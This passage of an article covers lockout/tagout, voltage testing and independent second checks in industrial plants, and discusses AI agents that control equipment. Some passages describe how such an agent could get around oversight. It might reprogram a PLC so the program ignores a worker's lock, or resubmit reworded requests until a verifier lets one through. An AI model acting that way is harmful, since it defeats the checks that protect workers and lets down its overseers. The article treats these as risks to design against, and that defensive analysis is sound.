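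Manufacturers had some reason to expect a different answer. According to *Lockout or tagout?*, an article in the trade magazine ISHN, an earlier OSHA letter had accepted a "safety disconnect system" as inherently fail-safe and equivalent to an isolating device. The system had laboratory-certified components in a sealed box, and an independent laboratory had analysed the risks. For many years, the industry widely took the letter to approve any similar system, and several companies went on to sell such equipment.

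If a plant with an AI agent uses remote isolation, even for minor servicing, the worker's safety depends more on how the isolation station is wired than on the padlock. The agent cannot override the lock if the station connects directly to the contactors, but it may be able to if the station sends its signal to a PLC that the agent can reprogram. In that case, the lock is just one input to a program, and a new version of the program might ignore it.

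### The case for trusting control circuits

Many safety engineers think the 1989 rule is too strict. Their main argument is that full lockout takes time, so people who only want to clear a jam are under pressure to skip it. Melissa Peters, a lawyer who used to work for California's workplace safety agency, told a US House subcommittee in May 2026 that the standard was "frozen in 1989 technology", according to the regulatory news service 3E. She said light curtains, laser scanners and monitored stops can often detect a worker and put the machine in a safe state faster and more reliably than someone following a series of manual steps. She also said many serious accidents happen during short jobs like clearing a jam, which fall between normal production and full lockout.

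This argument is strong for short, frequent jobs but much weaker for the fitter, whose repair takes hours and who would save only a few minutes by leaving the switch unlocked.

The American Society of Safety Professionals publishes a voluntary standard, ANSI/ASSP Z244.1, that has moved in the direction Peters wants. The 2016 edition made lockout or tagout the default and allowed alternatives only after the user had assessed the hazards and documented the risks. The society told 3E that the 2024 edition gives alternative methods equal status with lockout and adds cybersecurity considerations. The society wants the choice of method to depend on a demonstrated reduction in risk. For a machine with an AI agent, that demonstration would have to cover every command the agent could send and every program it could change, which a risk assessment done before the agent was added would not do.

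The courts have also narrowed OSHA's rule. In *Reich v. General Motors* (1996), the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit relied on the word "unexpected" in the lockout standard to hold that it does not apply where something warns the employee that the machine is about to start. OSHA thought this put workers in danger and proposed deleting the word in 2016, but industry associations objected and it remains in the rule, according to JD Supra. An employer in that circuit might therefore argue that lockout is unnecessary if an agent sounds a horn before every start. The fitter's safety would then depend on the agent sounding the horn and on her hearing it and getting her hands out in time.

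Adele Abrams, a lawyer who has handled hundreds of workplace fatality investigations, wants a new rule but has doubts about computers. She told 3E that technology had outstripped the current rule and that employers should not need a variance to use well-established protective equipment. But she also recalled a case involving a computer-based lockout system, in which a contractor and the host company misunderstood each other about the shutdown procedure. A crew powered down the computer, and equipment that everyone thought was isolated came back on and nearly killed an electrician who was working on it. Her account is a recollection and lacks technical details, but the system evidently had no equivalent of an open disconnect switch, which stays open when a computer loses power.

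### Two variances

OSHA has twice allowed a company to rely on control circuits for work that would otherwise need full lockout. The first was Nucor Steel Connecticut, whose workers had to grind the rolls in a rolling mill (Federal Register, 2019). Nucor used a trapped key, the one key needed to restart the machine, and workers kept it in a group lockbox while they were exposed to the hazard. Several safety relays monitored the circuit.

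When OSHA evaluated the system, it asked whether the exposed workers personally controlled the restart, whether they could verify that the power was off, and whether the company could identify everyone at risk before restarting. It also examined how the system could fail, and concluded that a welded contact or a relay error would not cause a critical failure without alerting the workers. It found that the system resisted bypassing as well as full lockout did. OSHA granted the variance in April 2016.

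A software block on pump B would do badly by the same criteria. The fitter would not control it personally, because whoever administers the permit system could lift it. The plant could identify the people at risk only if the permits were accurate. The fitter could verify the block only by trying to start the pump, and if it didn't start, she still wouldn't know whether the motor had power.

OSHA revoked Nucor's variance in August 2023 (*Nucor Steel Connecticut Incorporated; Revocation of Permanent Variance*, 2023). Nucor had written to the agency in May to say it had stopped doing the task and did not expect to resume it. The notice mentions no accident or fault, so the revocation is not evidence against the trapped key.

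The second variance is still in force and is the only one from the lockout rule in OSHA's *Variances in Effect & Interim Orders*. It belongs to Gestamp, which makes car parts in South Charleston, West Virginia. According to OSHA's *Gestamp West Virginia* (2021), the plant trims metal parts with a powerful laser inside an enclosed cell, and a turntable carries the parts in and out. At the end of every shift, workers spend about 15 minutes inside the cell sweeping up metal dust and scraps. Gestamp said that the laser took 30 minutes to several hours to power up after a complete shutdown, and that frequent shutdowns shortened its life. Cleaning with the power off would also require portable lamps and extension cords, which could trip or shock people, and the main electrical switches were not built for such frequent use.

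Gestamp's alternative is to lock the door open. When a door opens, an interlock switch blocks the laser beam and stops the machinery from moving. The operator slides a red bar across to keep the door from closing, and everyone who goes in puts a personal lock on the bar and takes the key inside. The operator checks that the control screen shows a fault message from the safety device, then presses the normal activation button to confirm that the turntable stays still. The button press tests the turntable's physical state as well as the state indicated by the message, but the workers rely on the interlock to block the beam.

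The procedure for leaving the cell is just as strict. Everyone except the crew leader leaves and removes their locks. The leader checks the cell for people and tools, presses a button on the inside of the cell door, gets out, removes the last lock and shuts the door. The door must close within three to four seconds of the button press, so that nobody can re-enter after the inspection. No remote operator or AI agent could complete this procedure, because someone has to be in the cell to press the button.

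OSHA accepted the design after reviewing analyses of its electrical isolation and its reliability. Gestamp maintained that no single fault could disable the protection. The conditions are narrow:

- The variance covers only cleaning, only this laser cell and only this plant. Any other servicing needs full lockout.
- A competent person must check the cell visually every day, inspect the work area every week, and test the components and procedures every month.
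- Gestamp must report any recordable injury from the procedure within eight hours, and send OSHA a report on how well the procedure works every January.
- OSHA must approve in advance any change to the procedure that affects Gestamp's ability to meet the conditions.

That last condition would matter most if Gestamp ever gave an AI agent access to the cell. An agent that only scheduled the parts to be cut might not affect the people cleaning, but one that could rewrite the interlock's logic would presumably need OSHA's approval, because the agency judged the system as a whole rather than each component separately.

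### Rulemaking by late 2026

OSHA has for years considered a general change that would let control circuits replace isolating devices for some jobs. In a 2019 request for information, it asked when this would be safe and what robots might require. The agency said that technical advances might have made some control circuits at least as safe as a mechanical switch. It was considering jobs, such as setting up a machine, that are too large for the minor servicing exception but don't involve extensive dismantling or entering places that are hard to escape from quickly. Replacing a pump seal means taking the pump apart, so it would probably still require a lock under such a rule.

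The federal regulatory agenda of 3 July 2026 scheduled a proposed rule for November, according to Safety+Health's *Trump administration issues latest regulatory agenda*. In the agenda entry, which a safety blog reproduces in SAFTENG's *OSHA Plans to submit another NPRM for LOTO in November*, OSHA classifies the change as deregulatory, argues that the existing rule impedes innovation, and lists the risks, costs and alternatives as "under development". OSHA does not appear to have published the proposal by early December. After publishing it, the agency must collect comments and write a final rule, so the 1989 definition still applies.

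The agenda entry does not mention AI agents. A new rule could accept monitored safety circuits without weakening the fitter's protection if it also required that nothing an agent can command or reprogram can influence them. Without that condition, a plant could get a control circuit approved and later connect an agent to the controller that runs it.

### What a lock does not stop

A lock secures one device, and most machines have more than one source of energy. Pump B's motor may contain a small anti-condensation heater on a separate circuit, which stays live when the main disconnect is open. If the fitter forgets the valves, water can turn the shaft. Even if she correctly locks every device on her list, she can still be in danger from one that the list omits.

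The agent also keeps control of everything outside the locks. If it raises the flow from pump A, the pressure rises against pump B's closed valves, and a valve that was holding may start to leak into the open casing. It might also open a drain line connected to the same pipe. The permit system should therefore limit what the agent can do to neighbouring equipment as well as to pump B, and whoever plans the isolation has to decide how far those limits extend.

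A lock also sends no signal to the agent. An agent that sends a start command and sees no flow may conclude that the pump is faulty and try something else, much as the agents in the Korean air-handling plant blamed the equipment when a setpoint had not moved. A contact on the disconnect switch can signal to the control system that the switch is open, so the agent stops counting on pump B as a standby. The signal helps operate the plant, but the fitter should not treat it as proof that the power is off.

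She may also lock the wrong switch, a mistake that recurs in accident records. Disconnects for similar pumps often stand side by side in the same cabinet. If she tries to start pump B, it should run and reveal the error before she puts her hands in. But if a fuse has blown in the motor's control circuit or an overload relay has tripped, the pump won't start even though its supply is live. Only a measurement at the conductors would then show her that the supply is still on.

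## Testing that the energy is gone

That measurement is an electrician's job. Suppose pump B's motor also needs a new supply cable. The electrician will handle bare conductors in the terminal box, a small enclosure on the motor where the cable ends. He has opened and locked the disconnect switch, but he still has to test the conductors, because the switch's position is only indirect evidence of the voltage in a box some distance away.

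Conductors can stay live after a worker opens and locks a switch. One of the switch's three blades may have stuck closed, or the worker may have locked another pump's switch. The wires of the motor's separately supplied heater may end in the same box as the motor's own wires. If the motor has permanent magnets, water flowing backwards through the pump can turn it into a generator. A live cable can also induce a voltage in a dead one beside it. In a letter of 12 December 2012, OSHA quotes its enforcement directive, which gives induced voltage and backfeed (current from the far side of a circuit) as reasons to test even parts presumed safe.

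### Live, dead, live

The usual American test comes from NFPA 70E, the National Fire Protection Association's standard for electrical safety at work. Section 120.6 of the 2024 edition has eight steps. The first six are much the same as lockout, and include checking that the blades of the disconnect switch are fully open, where they are visible. The seventh step is the test, and its wording appears in the minutes of a technical committee meeting (NFPA, 2025).

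The electrician first touches his tester to a source he knows is live and sees it respond. He then tests the conductors in the terminal box and goes back to the live source to check that the tester still works. Electricians call this sequence live-dead-live.

He has to test each phase conductor against the others and against ground. A three-phase motor has three phase conductors, so he takes six measurements, three between pairs and three to ground. Adding the heater's two wires and testing every combination would raise the number to 15. Neither kind of measurement is enough alone. On a typical 480-volt supply, a live conductor is at 277 volts to ground. If a fault has connected two conductors to the same live phase, the tester reads zero between them, and only the measurement to ground shows that they are live. On a supply with no connection to ground, a reading to ground may be misleadingly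 low, while a reading between two phases shows the full voltage.

A calculation with invented figures shows what proving the tester achieves. On each of 10,000 jobs, the electrician thinks he has isolated the circuit, but the conductors he is about to touch are live. The table gives the number of these jobs on which each fault would produce a false reading of zero.

| Fault | False zeros | What reveals it |
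|---|---|---|
| The tester was broken before he started | 50 | The first proof |
| The tester breaks during the test | 4 | The second proof |
| The tester's DC range has failed, and the circuit is DC | 6 | A proof on a DC source, but not on an AC one |
| The probe touches paint or insulation instead of metal | 10 | Neither proof |
| He tests the wrong box, which is dead | 10 | Neither proof |

He would wrongly conclude that the circuit was dead on 80 of the 10,000 jobs without the two proofs, and on 20 with them, or 26 if he always uses an AC source. If isolation fails on one job in 1,000, the proofs cut the overall risk of this mistake from eight to two in a million jobs.

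NFPA 70E accepts any known voltage source for the proof. SLAC, a national accelerator laboratory in California, also requires the source to match the circuit's type, AC or DC. A public comment asked NFPA to adopt a similar requirement, but a task group recommended rejecting it on the procedural ground that it was new material.

In the remaining 20 cases, the tester works but the electrician has measured the wrong thing. Some of these errors tend to coincide with a failed isolation. If he has confused pump B with pump C, he may open pump C's switch, test pump C's conductors and find no voltage, although pump B is still live. NFPA 70E therefore requires the test at each point of work, meaning on the conductors he is going to touch.

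The test result also goes out of date. SLAC treats its zero-voltage checks as invalid once anyone modifies the lockout. EFCOG's *ESCoP Position Paper 2024-01 TBT Voltage Testing* (2024), from a group of contractors that run US Department of Energy sites, lists occasions for another test: after the electrician has been away for an extended period, after a change of shift, when circuit conditions may have changed, and when the work moves to a new box. Where induced voltage or stored energy is possible, NFPA 70E adds an eighth step, connecting the conductors to ground with temporary cables. Unlike the test, the grounding keeps protecting the electrician during the work, because it makes the protective devices cut off the supply immediately if somebody restores it by mistake.

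### Who has to do the test

NFPA 70E is a consensus standard, but federal law also requires a test. *Selection and use of work practices* (29 CFR 1910.333, 2022) requires employers, with limited exceptions, to de-energise live parts before anyone works on or near them. According to the text at FindLaw, a qualified person must then operate the controls or otherwise verify that the equipment cannot restart. A qualified person must also use test equipment to check the parts employees will be exposed to, including for induced voltage and backfeed.

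The federal rule is weaker than NFPA 70E on checking that the tester works. It requires a check only on circuits above 600 volts, and only immediately after the test. The live-dead-live sequence for pump B's 480-volt motor therefore comes from NFPA 70E.

Whether someone is qualified depends on the equipment and the circumstances, as J. J. Keller explains, so an electrician may be qualified to test this motor but not the high-voltage switchgear that feeds the plant. OSHA's separate rule for power generation lists some of the skills needed, including determining the voltage of exposed parts, knowing how close one may get to them, and using protective equipment properly. Employers must also confirm through supervision and yearly inspections that employees follow the required practices.

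An AI agent is not a person whom the employer can train and watch at work, even if it answers questions about all these subjects correctly. It also cannot make somebody else qualified by giving them instructions. The consultant who prompted OSHA's 2012 letter had written a detailed step-by-step procedure and asked whether an employee who might not be qualified could follow it to verify that equipment was dead, and OSHA said no. The same answer would presumably apply to the fitter if she followed an agent's instructions on a tablet.

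### Indicator lamps and mounted testers

The consultant mainly asked about light-emitting diodes (LEDs) that are permanently wired to a disconnect switch and light up when any phase is live. He wanted to know whether workers could rely on them to verify isolation, either for mechanical work under the lockout rule or for electrical work under 1910.333.

OSHA rejected both uses. Correctly installed and maintained lamps might serve as a redundant indication that the switch was open. But the lockout rule requires the worker to take an affirmative step, such as trying to start the machine, and the electrical rule requires test equipment, which the lamps did not qualify as. OSHA added in the letter that the electrical rule generally does not permit testing at a point on the circuit remote from the parts the employee will touch, in case someone has de-energised the wrong circuit.

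A dark lamp also doesn't show that the conductors are dead, because the lamp would be dark if its LED had burnt out or its wire had come loose.

A permanently mounted absence-of-voltage tester avoids this by lighting a green lamp only after it has passed a series of checks. Panduit, an American manufacturer, introduced the first one in 2017. The 2018 edition of NFPA 70E added an exception that allowed a permanently mounted device in place of a portable one (White, 2018, *The 10 Most Important Changes in the 2018 NFPA 70e Standard*). The current exception requires the device to be listed for the purpose, to test every phase against the others and to ground, and to verify that it works on a known voltage before and after the test. According to a Panduit white paper, the 2024 edition added "at each point of work" to the main requirement for portable testers, matching the existing exception for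 mounted ones.

Manufacturers have these testers certified to the product standard UL 1436. Occupational Health & Safety's *Listing Requirements Help AVTs* (2019) explains that UL 1436 requires the user to start each test, partly so that the test happens at the equipment, where a wrong label or a similar panel next door is less likely to mislead the user. The standard also requires the active green indication and safety integrity level 3 for the tester's safety functions.

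Panduit's *VeriSafe AVT Knowledge Base* (2018) describes how the company's first model works. The electrician presses a button on the outside of the cabinet. The tester uses its battery to apply a known voltage to its own detection circuits, and two independent channels must both detect it. The tester then measures the voltage between the phases and from each phase to ground, repeating this self-test before and after each measurement. If every reading is below 3 volts and the connections are sound, the green light comes on for a few seconds. The threshold is above zero because dead industrial circuits often carry a small, harmless voltage from electrical noise. The whole test takes about ten seconds.

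If the test fails, a yellow light flashes once for a weak battery, twice for voltage, or four times if the tester cannot verify its connections. For the fitter with the blown control fuse, a tester mounted on the motor's supply would have flashed twice.

The connection check is the design's main weakness. Two separate wires run from the tester to each conductor, and the tester checks that current can pass from one wire to the other. This should be possible only if both are attached to the conductor, but current can also pass if the wires touch each other somewhere else. For example, an installer might join them at a terminal and run a single fused wire from there to the conductor. If the fuse blows while the conductor is live, the two wires are still connected to each other but not to the conductor. The tester then detects a connection, measures no voltage and turns on the green light.

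Panduit warns against joining the wires and advises against putting fuses between the tester and the test point. Electrical Business, a Canadian trade magazine, adds that wires can come loose and touch grounded metal, which gives the same false result. It also lists as problems loose cables inside the cabinet, use on circuits beyond the tester's rating, and operators misreading the fault codes.

Level 3 corresponds to less than one dangerous failure in ten million hours of operation, which is more than 1,000 years. That figure applies to the tester's hardware and firmware, so it is a poor guide to how often an electrician wires one up wrongly. Panduit says that the tester can test only at the point where it is installed, and that every panel where people do electrical work needs its own. A tester in pump B's starter cabinet would not detect voltage on the heater's wires in the terminal box,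 so the electrician would still need his portable tester there.

### The 2027 edition

The 2027 edition of NFPA 70E keeps the mounted-tester exception to the testing step and adds a third exception, which requires employers to use additional methods if a voltage test alone does not show that equipment is de-energised. *2027 NFPA 70E Update* (Phillips, 2026), a preview by a committee member, gives the example of circuits with very little voltage but a dangerous current. Brainfiller's *2027 NFPA 70E*, from Phillips's training company, explains how this happens in airfield lighting. A regulator keeps the current steady and lets the voltage vary, so the voltage at a lamp is low while the circuit is complete. If someone removes the lamp, the transformer feeding it can produce a hazardous voltage at the connection. The electrician therefore has to check for current with an ammeter.

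By August 2026 the edition was out, and Rice's *NFPA 70E 2027* advised employers to identify which circuits need the extra tests. An agent could help by searching the plant's drawings for current transformers and similar equipment, and an electrician could then check its list.

Manufacturers disagree about test points, a cheaper alternative to mounted testers. A test point is a socket on the cabinet door that is wired to the conductors through a high resistance, and the electrician plugs a portable meter into it. Panduit's *NFPA 70e Technical Committee* (2026) claims that the committee has issued a "formal interpretation" under which test points do not meet the requirement. Rockwell Automation's *Use Point of Work Electrical Safety Devices* argues that newer products do not replace or negate established methods.

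The committee minutes support Panduit's claim less strongly than its wording suggests. The statement it relies on is a task group's proposed reply to a public comment that the group wanted to reject. Panduit still has the better engineering argument. An electrician can check that his meter works before and after the test, but if the wire behind the socket has broken, the meter will read zero even when the conductor is live.

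### The case for automation

An electrician using a portable tester has to open the cabinet and bring the probes close to the conductors to find out whether they are dead. The test is most dangerous when the isolation has failed, because he is then working beside live metal. Design & Development Today's *Misconceptions on Absence of Voltage Testing* reports high historical rates of shock and electrocution during the test.

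A mounted tester lets a worker check whether the energy is gone with the door closed. According to the Daily Reporter (2026), the worker then doesn't have to choose a portable tester, or wear clothing that protects against an electrical explosion and cross the restricted approach boundary, inside which the risk of shock is greater. The automatic test is also quicker. Electrical Business' *Absence of voltage testing* puts the manual procedure at 20 minutes, and the automatic one takes less than a hundredth as long. Speed matters because, as with lockout, people are more likely to skip a slow procedure.

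A mounted tester would also deal with most of the faults in the table. It would detect its own failure, as the manual proofs do for the tester they check, and it would usually detect a bad contact, which the manual proofs cannot. It would add installation faults of its own, but an electrician can look for those when commissioning it, with no urgent job waiting. Most of the published arguments for mounted testers come from manufacturers and the trade press, and a comparison of injuries at plants with and without them would be stronger evidence. Still, the basic argument is sound, because the test is done with the door closed and nobody can touch a conductor during it.

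### Reading the tester over a network

Letting an AI agent read the result seems a small further step. Even the first Panduit model had output contacts that close only while the green light is on, so that a control system can record the test. *Panduit Launches Improved VeriSafe 2.0 Absence of Voltage Tester*, in Drives and Controls, describes the second model's network module, which reports diagnostics in real time. According to a pre-release Panduit data sheet from September 2021, the module provides voltages, test results, fault codes and times, refreshed every two seconds. The module's communications are isolated from the safety function, so an agent on the network should not be able to turn on the green light.

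An agent could use this data to establish that a particular tester passed its checks at a particular time, but not that the electrician may now touch the conductors.

A passing test result may be out of date. If a worker tests at 14:00 and someone connects a standby generator at 14:20, the latest test result at 14:25 is still a pass. The agent can also check the continuous voltage readings, but these are designed for 40 to 1,000 volts, whereas the tester's safety circuit uses a 3-volt threshold. A low or missing continuous reading therefore cannot replace a new test.

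A passing result may also come from the wrong cabinet. An electrician who presses the button is standing in front of the equipment but can still choose the wrong panel, as happened on ten jobs in 10,000 in the invented example. An agent relies on a list that matches network addresses to machines. If the list swaps pumps B and C, the agent will check the wrong pump on every job involving either one until someone corrects the list.

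Swapped labels and reset clocks are common enough in real plants that an agent should check for both. The sample screen in Panduit's data sheet, though probably only a mock-up, has examples of both. It shows 480 volts from each line to ground and 277 volts between lines, which is the reverse of a normal supply. One of its two test results is dated February 2000, long before the product existed.

NFPA 70E accepts the mounted tester as an instrument, but 1910.333 requires a qualified person to use it, and UL 1436 requires a user to start the test. An agent that reads a stored result meets neither requirement. The ban on remote testing in OSHA's letter concerns where on the circuit the test takes place and does not address how far away the person reading the result may be, so a qualified electrician who started the test at the panel and then read the result on a screen might comply. OSHA does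 not appear to have ruled on networked testers, and a plant that wanted to rely on one in this way should ask OSHA first.

The agent may use the readings more freely as a reason to stop. If the permit system lists pump B as isolated but the tester reads 480 volts, the agent can alert the supervisor and the permit system can refuse to issue the electrician's permit. If the tester is wrong, the plant loses some time. The agent can also watch for events that make a test out of date, such as a shift change or an altered lockout, and remind the electrician to repeat it. An alarm for voltage returning during a job is useful, but because the data is two seconds old, the alarm may come after the shock, so the lock and the grounding cables have to prevent the shock.

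### Pressure, motion and chemicals

Before the fitter opens the pump casing, she needs evidence that the water inside is no longer under pressure. A green light on the motor's supply doesn't show this, so she usually opens a bleed point, a small valve on the section of pipe between the closed valves. The trapped water should run out and the flow should stop. If it keeps running, one of the closed valves is leaking.

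If a bleed never runs, the pipe may be empty or the bleed may be plugged with rust or scale. The worker should therefore check that the bleed is clear, for example by seeing water come out before closing the main valves, just as an electrician proves a voltage tester before relying on it. The worker should then leave the bleed open so that any leak drains away instead of building up pressure.

An agent could read a pressure gauge instead, but the gauge's connection can block too, and a gauge made for high pressures may not show a small one. Suppose a gauge that reads up to 40 bar shows zero when 0.2 bar remains in a vessel. On a round cover half a metre across, that pressure exerts a force of roughly 3,900 newtons, about the weight of 400 kilograms. This could kill someone undoing the last bolt.

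In its 2012 letter, OSHA accepts trying to start the machine as a test for motion, after the worker has gone round the isolation points and checked that coasting parts such as flywheels and saw blades have stopped. A jammed machine would stay still even with the power on, so for that case OSHA points to a test instrument. Trying to start the machine can also miss energy that the start button does not release. For example, trapped hydraulic pressure may hold up the ram of a press when the worker pushes the start button, and the ram may fall an hour later when someone disconnects a hose. NFPA 70E therefore requires lockout procedures to provide for releasing springs or restraining the machinery where necessary.

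Capacitors store electrical charge and can remain dangerous after the supply is off. NFPA 70E requires workers to discharge them before touching the equipment, and to short-circuit and ground the larger ones. For one high-capacity type, draft NFPA text would require a written method covering how long the discharge should take and how to test for voltage afterwards. An agent could time the discharge and warn workers if it is slow, which may indicate a failed resistor.

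Checking for hazardous chemicals requires a gas test. The tester first exposes the detector to a known gas to confirm that it works, just as the electrician starts with a live source. A working detector can still miss the danger. Heavy vapours collect at the bottom of a vessel, out of reach of a probe at the top. One common type of flammable-gas sensor burns a little of the gas, which requires oxygen, so in a vessel filled with nitrogen it can read close to zero however much fuel is present. Sludge can also release more vapour when someone disturbs it. An agent that monitors fixed detectors all day is better than people at noticing such a change, but someone has to put the detectors in the right places.

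### Position sensors, cameras and robots

The relief valve at Three Mile Island had no position sensor. What such a sensor shows depends on where it is mounted. A switch on the actuator shows that the actuator moved, but if the stem has snapped, the disc that blocks the pipe may not have moved with it. Even a sensor on the disc cannot show whether the closed valve is leaking. Checking the bleed point can show this.

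Cameras can cover some of the visual checks. A camera looking through a cabinet window may show that all three blades of a disconnect switch are open, which is better evidence than the handle's position. It may also show that the fitter's lock is in place, that the guard is off pump B, or that someone is standing next to the pump. An agent that saw a person there would have good reason not to start the pump. Seeing no one is weaker evidence that the area is clear, because a person could be behind the motor or the video could have frozen. OSHA treats even an in-person visual inspection as a preliminary to the test, since an open switch does not rule out backfeed.

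An inspection robot can go to the pump, scan its code to confirm it is the right one, look behind the motor, and carry a thermal camera or gas detector into places that are dangerous for people. These observations do not depend on the control system's tags, so they can reveal a wrong tag. They are less independent if the agent proposing to start the pump also chooses where the robot looks and interprets the pictures.

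A robot might eventually hold the electrician's probes too. It would need to find bare metal, press firmly enough for good contact, and check that the tester works before and after the test. Under 1910.333, a qualified person must use the test equipment, but the rule does not explicitly require him to hold it. An electrician who controlled the robot from behind a barrier, chose the conductors and read the meter himself could reasonably argue that he had done the test. He could not reasonably argue this if the robot chose the conductors and an agent reported the result.

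## Separate second checks and how much they reduce error

An electrician who tests the wrong terminal box usually believes it is the right one, so testing it again will tell him little. A colleague who finds the box for herself may notice the mistake. American nuclear plants have had to make second checks of this kind since the accident at Three Mile Island, and reliability analysts have tried to estimate how many errors they catch. That depends mostly on how independent the second check is, and independence is also the difficulty with using one AI model to check another.

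### Second checks in nuclear plants

At Three Mile Island, the relief valve was in the wrong position, and so were valves on the auxiliary feedwater system, a backup supply of water to the steam generators. In November 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published NUREG-0737, a plan of improvements. Under item I.C.6, a second qualified operator should verify the positions of valves and switches when equipment important to safety returns to service. A plant may run a functional test instead, but only if the test can prove that everything involved is correctly aligned. NRC's *Information Notice No. 84-51* (1984), which reprints parts of the item, warns that a common test, running a pump on recirculation, may not check every valve.

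The NRC issued the notice because the errors had continued. In April 1983 one reactor at Turkey Point in Florida was at full power, and one of the three auxiliary feedwater pumps was out for maintenance. An operator was told to check that the valves on some new steam lines were shut and to hang two tags on them. Five days later the same operator realised that the tags were on the old steam lines, which drove the other two pumps. Those valves were shut, so neither pump could run.

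The US Department of Energy (DOE) explains how to make such checks in its *Guide to Good Practices for Independent Verification* (1993), written for the contractors who run its sites. In independent verification, a qualified person who neither watched the job nor took part in it checks the result. DOE recommends separating the verifier and the operator by time and distance. A verifier who watches an operator read the procedure, find the label and turn the valve will naturally assume that it all went correctly, but one who comes later and works through the procedure and labels from the beginning is likely to find a mistake if there is one.

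A check made afterward doesn't help if a mistake does immediate damage or leaves no trace. A technician who connects a temporary wire to the wrong terminals may shut down critical equipment before anyone can check the connection. If the bolts on a cover must be tightened in a particular order, the finished cover does not show whether the technician followed it. For these jobs, DOE recommends concurrent dual verification. Two people identify the component separately and agree on what to do, and then one watches the other do it.

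Peer checking is a less formal version for routine work. A worker asks a colleague to check that he has his hand on the right control. This can prevent a slip, but the colleague often gets most of her information from the worker.

Starting pump B is more like connecting the temporary wire than closing a valve, because the shaft turns almost immediately on command. The second check therefore has to happen before the agent sends the command. To keep the check independent, the checker should decide which pump to start, and whether it is safe to start, before seeing the agent's answer.

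DOE also restricts what counts as evidence. It prefers a physical check at the equipment. To verify that a hand-operated valve is closed, for example, the verifier tries to turn it further in the closed direction. Instrument readings are weaker evidence. Voltage on a circuit does not prove that a breaker is closed if the circuit has another supply. DOE accepts remote position indicators only when radiation or another hazard keeps people away, because some faulty indicators have gone unnoticed for a long time. NRC is less strict and accepts a control-room reading for one of the two verifications if it positively shows the equipment's position.

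DOE also recommends that someone independently verify every lockout, which OSHA's rule does not require. When a plant takes one of two pumps out of service, DOE recommends verifying that nobody has isolated the other by mistake. Before the fitter starts on pump B, a second person would check pump A as well as pump B.

A verifier who finds a discrepancy should stop and tell the supervisor rather than correct it, because the verifier may be wrong. An AI checker that could change the agent's setpoints would break this rule, and nobody would have checked its correction.

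DOE's closest precedent for checking software is a rule about how reactor operators estimate, before start-up, how far they must withdraw the control rods. In at least two incidents, errors in this calculation went unnoticed until the start-up was under way. DOE then told its reactor sites to do the calculation twice, independently. If a site uses a computer program, it must determine the inputs twice. Checking the inputs makes sense for a tested program that always gives the same answer to the same inputs, but a language model's reasoning needs to be checked as well.

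### Calculating the value of a second check

The usual method for estimating how many errors a checker will miss comes from Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (1980), which deals mainly with nuclear plants. They estimated that a checker misses one error in ten on a routine check with a written list, two in ten without a list, and one in 100 on a hands-on check with a measuring instrument. They had no objective data on checkers in nuclear plants, so they relied on their experience in weapons production and on studies of factory inspectors, who found between 30 and 90 per cent of defects.

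The handbook also has formulas for dependence, the tendency of one person's error to make another's more likely. A dependent checker is more likely to miss an error than a fully independent one, because the checker may misread the same label as the first person or trust that person too much.

Suppose an AI agent makes one error in every 100 actions, or 100 errors in 10,000 actions, and N is 0.1.

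| Dependence | Probability of missing an error | With N = 0.1 | Undetected errors per 10,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | N | 0.1 | 10 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.145 | 14.5 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.229 | 22.9 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.55 | 55 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 100 |

The formulas can be read as dividing errors into those the checker accepts without examining and those the checker examines as well as an independent person would. The share accepted without examination is half at high dependence, one in seven at moderate dependence and one in 20 at low dependence.

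Independence matters more than the checker's skill. Suppose a plant replaces its checker with one that is 100 times better, so that N falls from 0.1 to 0.001. If the check is fully independent, the number of undetected errors falls from 10 to 0.1. At high dependence, it falls only from 55 to 50.

The formulas were made for people and are only an analogy for AI models. Their numbers are rough even for people. Yang and Park (2026) point out in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that the shares of one in 20, one in seven and one in two never had a documented basis. The handbook recommended revising them, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than 40 years.

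Yang and Park tried to measure dependence from the mistakes of student operators starting up a simulated reactor. For their eight example pairs of actions, their estimates ranged from about 20 per cent to 100 per cent, all above the handbook's moderate level. But each estimate comes from at most 16 trials, and in every pair at least one student got both actions wrong, which pushes the estimates up. The students were also carrying out successive steps of a procedure, not checking someone else's work. The results are a reason to distrust the low-dependence formula, but they don't provide a replacement.

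Additional checkers find fewer errors than they would if their checks were independent. Swain and Guttmann describe an experiment at an electronics plant in which the first inspection found 45 per cent of the defects and the next two found about 15 per cent each, for a total of 75 per cent. Three independent inspections, each as good as the first, would have found 83 per cent. Inspections after the sixth found essentially nothing. For routine work in a nuclear plant, Swain and Guttmann advise analysts to assume that a second checker misses half of the errors that reach it and to give no credit for a third.

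A check can also become worthless while the paperwork still looks correct. Swain and Guttmann saw this at a factory where an inspector was supposed to look up how tight a bolt should be and then read the meter on the assembler's wrench. Instead, the inspector, a friend of the assembler, asked him what the setting should be. The assembler then tightened the bolt while watching the inspector, not the meter, until the inspector said it was fine. An analyst who assumed that this inspection caught 90 per cent of errors would have underestimated the failures by a factor of ten. An AI reviewer that reads only the agent's summary of what it is about to do, and why, likewise relies on information from the party it is checking.

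### Do second checks make people careless?

Swain and Guttmann call it a misconception that people take less care when they know someone will check their work, a common objection to second checks. They accept that this could happen, but argue that the first person's work would have to become much worse to cancel out the benefit of the check, and they knew of no such case in the kind of work they studied.

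The table shows how many times more errors the agent or worker could make before the plant was worse off than with no check. The limit is ten times as many if the check is fully independent, about seven times at low dependence, and only 1.8 times at high dependence. At complete dependence, any loss of care makes the plant worse off. The objection is therefore weak against a good second check and quite strong against one like Joe's.

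This is an argument from estimated error rates, and Swain and Guttmann do not cite an experiment that measured how carefully people work with and without a checker. They are more worried about the checker, who tends to miss even clearly visible errors when the other person has a reputation for reliability, and may take more care over a novice's work. If people treat AI agents in the same way, their checks will get worse as the agent's record gets better. (Over-reliance by operators is a large subject in itself.)

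Adding a checker may make an AI agent's owner less careful, even though it doesn't make the agent itself any less careful. The owner might choose a cheaper model, or let the agent control more equipment, because they expect the checker to catch mistakes.

Software can also get past a checker by trying repeatedly. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) analyses systems in which a model keeps producing answers until one passes the check. Suppose the agent wrongly believes that pump B is free, and each reworded request has an independent 10 per cent chance of passing. The chance that at least one of ten requests passes is 65 per cent. A good remedy is DOE's rule for discrepancies, which would send a refused request to a supervisor rather than back to the agent for another try.

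### Can one AI model check another?

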